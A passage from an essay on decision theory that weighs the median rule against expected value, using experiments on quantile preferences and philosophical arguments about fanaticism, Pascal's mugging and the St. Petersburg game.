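The complaint that the median is too specific would be weaker if people also used it for other gambles. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, tested the broader idea that each person judges a gamble by some quantile of its payoffs, not necessarily the median. Sixty-one students at the University of Arizona each made 242 choices between two lotteries. One paid $6 or $10, and the other paid $2 or a top prize of $16 or $24. The probabilities varied from choice to choice.

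For each student, de Castro and colleagues estimated the quantile that best fitted the student's choices and the curvature of a utility function in which utility is a power of money. They then counted how many choices each model predicted correctly. In a second part, students picked a rule for a computer to use in choosing for them. Three of the rules maximized an average, and three maximized the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile. The median was the most popular of the percentile rules. In the published version, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) report that the quantile model did better than expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure.

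This is good evidence that some people pay attention to quantiles, but the share who use the median must be smaller, because the model could fit any quantile to each person. The average estimate was the 42nd percentile. The rival model was also simple and did not allow for people misjudging probabilities. The students as a group chose the riskier lottery more often when its top prize rose from $16 to $24, which should not affect anyone who uses a quantile, because the prize is the highest on offer either way.

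The estimates also conflict with the Magdeburg experiment. About 80% of the students in Arizona had estimated quantiles between the 30th and 60th percentiles. In Magdeburg, anyone who judged the game by a quantile below the 62.5th percentile should have refused the three-toss game at €2.75, but 80% of people bought it. These were different people in different countries, but a theory in which each person has a fixed quantile could explain both results only if the two groups differed greatly.

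Other work suggests that the mean influences people's choices more than the median heuristic implies. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016) invited researchers to submit models that predict choices in a wide range of gambles, and received 25. The 12 most accurate were all variants of the organizers' own model, which starts from the mean and adds tendencies such as pessimism and an effort to avoid regret.

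### How the question is asked

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from their methods. In Neugebauer's restaurant survey, 99 people said they would pay €5 or more for the game, but only 19 bought it when the interviewers then offered it to them for €5. Hypothetical answers can therefore be much too high. They can also be careless. In a pilot study by Erev and colleagues, more than 30% of people preferred a hypothetical gamble with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of winning 1 to not gambling. That choice fits the median, which is a gain of 1, but people may not have thought about a loss they would never have to pay.

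Auction bids can also be lower than what the game is worth to the bidders. In an earlier session with 115 first-year students in Hannover, the median bids in the four groups were between €0.10 and €0.99, although the game always paid at least €1. These students may have been hoping for a bargain instead of stating what the game was worth to them. Low bids are therefore weak evidence of low valuations, and a median bid near €1.50 could reflect a mix of bargain hunting and higher valuations.

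Whether people have to pay also matters. Erev and colleagues gave 125 Israeli students a choice, for real stakes, between a sure 9 shekels and a truncated game with a mean of 9 and a median between 2 and 4. The students chose the game 38% of the time. In Magdeburg, only 17% bought a very similar nine-toss game for €8.75. Paying probably feels more like a loss than giving up a sure gain does. People who valued the game at its median would not have taken it in either experiment.

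Differences in method can't explain all the results. Neugebauer asked everyone in the restaurant the same question, and the answers still changed with prizes that have no effect on the median. In the reversed games, each person faced all nine lengths in the same format, and people became less willing to play as the median result improved.

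## The median as a rule for rational choice, and fanaticism

Under the median rule, one ought to choose the option with the highest median outcome. Hayden and Platt did not recommend this rule, and it needs support from something other than people's bids, because a common habit can still be a mistake. Buffon's cut-off of 1/10,000 for negligible chances also rests on a common habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he chose that figure because a healthy man of 56 ignores a chance of about that size of dying within a day, which is a good reason only if such everyday reactions are rational.

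### The case for the rule

Every gamble has a median, even if its mean is infinite or undefined. A median chooser, someone who follows the median rule, can therefore put a finite price on both the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games.

The rule also needs only a ranking of outcomes. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives the examples of careers and school grades, which people can rank without agreeing on how far apart they are. To calculate an expected utility, someone would first have to turn the grades into numbers, and the choice of numbers could determine the result.

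Rostek gives axioms for choosing by a quantile. Under the central one, each option has a pivotal event whose outcome settles the option's value. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference as long as the better ones stay better than the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay worse. Rostek credits the economist Manski with the first study of quantiles as a decision rule, in 1988, and reports a theorem that Chambers published in 2009. Chambers showed that a rule must essentially be a quantile rule if it uses only the ranking of outcomes and never ranks an option below one that has no better chance of reaching any level.

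These results cover every quantile, from the worst possible outcome to the best, and none of them singles out the median. In Rostek's model, the choice of quantile reflects how much downside risk a person tolerates, so the axioms lead to the median only for someone who already has the matching risk tolerance. Rostek also advises against using quantiles when the spread of outcomes matters.

Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, makes the more practical argument that a median chooser "will expect to win", since the result has at least a 50% chance of reaching the median. Armstrong also likes how the rule handles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomical reward. Someone who maximises the mean will pay if the promised reward is large enough, however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it, while a median chooser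 will refuse.

### Chances just below one half

Pascal's mugging is a case of fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that that chance of winning it is better than the sure good. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this view. Someone who chooses by the median rejects it, because a gamble that gives a prize with probability below one half, and nothing otherwise, has a median of zero.

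Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show the drawbacks of any such denial in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, which looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living past that night.

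A median chooser accepts the first 692 trades, which leave a 50.04% chance of living 10^692 years. The next trade would lower the chance of survival to 49.99% and the median to zero, so the median chooser stops there. This is an odd compromise, because the chooser has given up a certain year of life for a gamble with an almost even chance of dying that night, yet refuses ten times as many years because the risk would rise by 0.05 percentage points.

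Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must do one of three things: accept tiny chances of enormous prizes in place of any sure good, sometimes refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize no matter how much larger the prize becomes, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They consider one version of the second option especially implausible, in which a prize whose chance is below some threshold is never better than a prize, however small, whose chance is above it. The median rule does this with a threshold of one half, so it ranks a 49.9% chance of saving a billion lives below a 50.1% chance of saving one.

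The median is also insensitive to the size of losses. A gamble with a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of ruin has a median of $1, so someone who chooses by the median accepts it, however severe the ruin. Beckstead and Thomas find indifference to the size of losses even harder to defend than indifference to the size of gains.

When the chance of a good crosses one half, the median rule is more extreme than expected value. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real decisions involve small changes to middling chances, as when one more vote slightly improves a candidate's prospects. Suppose someone can raise the chance of a good worth a million units from 49.9999% to 50.0001%. This raises the mean by two units but the median from zero to a million. A median chooser would give up a sure gain of 999,999 units for that change.

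### Single choices and whole policies

The median rule violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when some chance event may replace both with the same third outcome. A 60% chance of $10 has a median of $10, so it ranks above a sure $5. Now suppose a prior draw lets the person keep the chosen option with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves them nothing. The first option becomes a 36% chance of $10, with a median of zero, while the second becomes a 60% chance of $5, with a median of $5. Someone who follows the median rule and commits to the $5 before the draw will want to switch if the draw succeeds, and would even pay to do so, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

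Bundles cause a related problem, because the median rule can reject gambles considered one by one but accept them together. A $1 ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 has a mean gain of $9 but a median result of a $1 loss, so a median chooser refuses it. A bundle of 1,000 independent tickets has a median of ten wins and a median gain of $9,000, with only about one chance in 23,000 of losing money. A median chooser would buy a bundle of 69 tickets but not 68, because 69 is the smallest number with a better-than-even chance of a win.

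Armstrong replies that a person should choose only once, by working out the median result of every policy for a whole life and adopting the one with the highest median. Independence then does not apply, because no separate choices remain. The mean and median never differ by more than the standard deviation, if it exists, and over many independent choices the standard deviation usually shrinks relative to the mean. A lifelong median policy would therefore often resemble maximizing the mean.

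Armstrong also describes where the resemblance fails. If the lifetime chance of dying for want of a seatbelt is below 50%, and wearing one is a slight nuisance, someone who follows the median rule never wears one. Someone who applies the rule to all of life's dangers together takes more precautions, but only enough to bring the total chance of death just below one half. Armstrong adds injuries of varying severity to the calculation, which brings the policy closer to ordinary prudence.

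The reply also means that the rule no longer limits what a play of the St. Petersburg game can be worth. The median per play grows without limit as the bundle grows, so a median chooser should buy at any price per play if the bundle is large enough. For high prices, the number of plays needed is absurdly large (around 10^59 at $100 each). Armstrong accepts the parallel result for Pascal's mugging, that a median chooser should pay if the muggings are independent and numerous enough.

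Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues for the mean by considering whole series of decisions, claiming that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value throughout such a series. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to long-run arguments of this sort because people live only once and make too few decisions for rare wins to average out. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2020) finds the objection reasonable for choices about one's own life, but argues that it has less force in moral decisions because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people.

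De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences*, keep the separate choices and make them consistent by working backwards. At each stage, they replace what comes later with its quantile, treated as a sure sum. In the example above, the 60% chance of $10 counts as $10 once the draw has succeeded. Before the draw, the whole gamble therefore counts as a 60% chance of $10, which also has a median of $10, so the person has no reason to switch later.

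A drawback of this consistency is that the value of a prize depends on how its chance is divided into stages. Leaving aside any discount for delay, a $10 prize that requires winning twenty successive 60% chances is still valued at $10, although the overall chance of getting it is about 1 in 27,000. The same prize offered at the same overall chance in a single draw is valued at zero.

### Uncertainty about everything else

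The examples so far include only the outcomes of the gamble itself. But a person's final wealth, or the total good in the world, also depends on many unpredictable things that the gamble doesn't affect. If a median chooser compares total outcomes, this background uncertainty changes the results. The following calculation bears on arguments that Wilkinson and Tarsney have made, but it is not theirs.

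Let the background vary along a normal curve with standard deviation σ, independently of a gamble that pays V with probability p and nothing otherwise. The gamble then raises the median of the total by an amount m, which satisfies

(1 − p) Φ(m/σ) + p Φ((m − V)/σ) = 1/2,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. When V is small compared with σ, m is close to pV, the mean. As V grows without limit, the second term vanishes. For a 1% chance, m then approaches about 0.013σ and never exceeds it. With a standard deviation of $10,000, a 1% chance of each prize is worth the following:

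| Prize | Mean | Rise in the median |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $9.98 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $86 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $127 |

Background uncertainty therefore removes much of what was wrong with the rule. A median chooser now buys a single $1 ticket. The 49% chance of ruin lowers the median by about two standard deviations, far more than the possible $1 is worth. The rule still avoids fanaticism, because no prize with a 1% chance can outweigh a sure $130. However, the same limit applies to losses, so a median chooser would accept a 1% chance of losing any amount for a sure $130.

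It also exposes the rule to what Wilkinson calls the Indology Objection, the argument that people who deny fanaticism often fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more. The median chooser, for example, buys the $1 ticket while knowing that they would have reason to refuse it if they learned exactly how the background would turn out. Whatever they learned, the ticket would again have a median result of minus $1.

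Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, draws a more favourable lesson from background uncertainty. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that with enough background uncertainty, many gambles with a higher mean come to dominate alternatives that they would not dominate in isolation. Every quantile of the total is then at least as high, so the alternative cannot rank higher under the median rule. If the background is normally distributed, the $1 ticket falls just short of dominance, because the certain cost of $1 outweighs the chance of winning at totals about 100 standard deviations below the average.

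### Other rules that depart from the mean

The median is one of many rules that put a finite price on the St. Petersburg game. For each rule, the table shows the price of a single play with a $1 seed and how likely a prize must be to affect that price.

| Rule | Price | Chance a prize needs |
|---|---|---|
| Median (midpoint) | $1.50 | 50% |
| Mean, ignoring outcomes with a chance below 1/10,000 | $6.50 | 1/10,000 |
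| Mean, ignoring outcomes with a chance below 1/100,000 | $8 | 1/100,000 |
| 99th percentile | $64 | Just over 1% |

All four rules avoid fanaticism, because each disregards sufficiently small chances of a prize. But the 99th percentile sets a peculiar price for the game, because someone who pays $64 gets the money back only once in 64 plays on average.

Ignoring unlikely outcomes gives values closer to the mean in ordinary cases, but the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability far below any sensible threshold, so a person who ignored such outcomes would have nothing left to consider. Nicholas Smith, a recent defender of the idea, lets the threshold vary from gamble to gamble. Wilkinson notes that Smith prefers to set it below the smallest probability whenever a gamble has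 finitely many outcomes. That version changes the price of the St. Petersburg game but doesn't exclude fanaticism. Yoaav Isaacs has also shown that Smith's principle, combined with another that Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, in which a person ignores the most extreme parts of the distribution, such as the best and worst 0.01%, except to break ties. This solves the problem of dividing outcomes but still leaves a threshold where value changes suddenly. Tail discounting also doesn't affect small changes in middling chances. Tarsney, who credits Petra Kosonen with similar points, observes that it gives the same answer as expected value when a person can slightly reduce a 50% chance of disaster.

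Any upper limit on utility rules out fanaticism without requiring a probability threshold. If utility equals money up to 2^24 dollars (about $17 million) and then stays constant, the St. Petersburg game is worth $13. The drawback appears when outcomes are close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss between 10^10 years of happy life and an hour of misery. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, bounded utility implies that a person should refuse to extend the happy life to 10^80 years if doing so would also make the possible misery one second longer.

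Lara Buchak's theory gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In one of Buchak's examples, a person squares the chance of getting at least a given amount. If that person's utility is proportional to money, the risk-weighted value of the St. Petersburg game is exactly $1.50, the midpoint of the median range. The two values no longer match if the prizes quadruple with each tail instead of doubling, because the midpoint rises only to $2.50 while the risk-weighted value becomes infinite. The theory also permits fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas explain, because the square of a tiny chance is still above zero and a large enough prize can make up for the low probability. Only a limit on utility, or a weight of zero for small chances, would prevent this.

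Tarsney proves that no rule can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without serious drawbacks. In its general form, the intuition is that a sufficiently large sure improvement always beats a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever is at stake. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, each worth 1,001 units, and that adding one unit to every state is enough to outweigh a loss of any size in a single state. Each of 1,000 steps adds one unit to every state and then removes 1,001 units from a different state. Every step looks like an improvement, but at the end each state is worth only 1,000 units, which is worse than at the start. Tarsney describes a rule based on comparing quantiles that respects the intuition, but it leads to circular preferences of this kind.

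### Whether fanaticism is acceptable

These difficulties are part of Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism. Most people reject it because it seems absurd, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small chances are unreliable. Mock jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

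Wilkinson also argues that people who deny fanaticism face a dilemma. Either their ranking of two gambles can change when every prize is multiplied by the same number, or it depends absurdly on minute differences in probability. The median rule avoids the first problem, since doubling every prize doubles every median. It therefore has the second problem, because its ranking can change when a probability moves slightly past one half.

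Another argument is that the right choice shouldn't depend on things nobody can affect. Wilkinson calls it the Egyptology Objection, because it seems absurd that the right choice today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. The median rule avoids this problem if the background is certain, since adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises every median equally. It fails when the background is uncertain, as an example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas shows. Suppose there is a 49.9% chance that a distant galaxy contains a thousand happy lives. One option creates a billion lives here if the distant lives exist. The other creates a thousand here in a separate event with a 0.2% chance. The first option leaves a 50.1% chance of no lives at all, so its median is zero. The second gives a 50.1% chance of a thousand lives in total, counting the distant ones, so its median is a thousand.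 Someone who follows the median rule therefore prefers a 0.2% chance of creating a thousand lives to a 49.9% chance of creating a billion.

Philosophers still dispute these arguments. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell raised objections to the Egyptology argument, and Wilkinson (2023) defends its premises against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) returned to the subject in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*.

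Fanaticism has its own problems, centred on the St. Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who accepts fanaticism must also accept that some gamble of the St. Petersburg type is better than any of its possible prizes. Someone who holds one of two independent gambles of this kind would therefore prefer the other however the first turns out, yet beforehand the two are equally good. The only way to avoid this is to deny that an option is at least as good overall if its outcome is at least as good in every case, which is even harder to believe. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, fanaticism leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good.

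Tarsney favours a position between fanaticism and its denial, where a person may have no settled preference between a sure improvement and a small chance of something vastly better. Such a person can repeatedly take the sure improvement, but each choice counts as a preference that later choices must respect. In the sequence of 1,000 steps, this person could take the first 999 but would have to refuse the last, because all 1,000 steps together would exchange 1,001 units in every state for 1,000.
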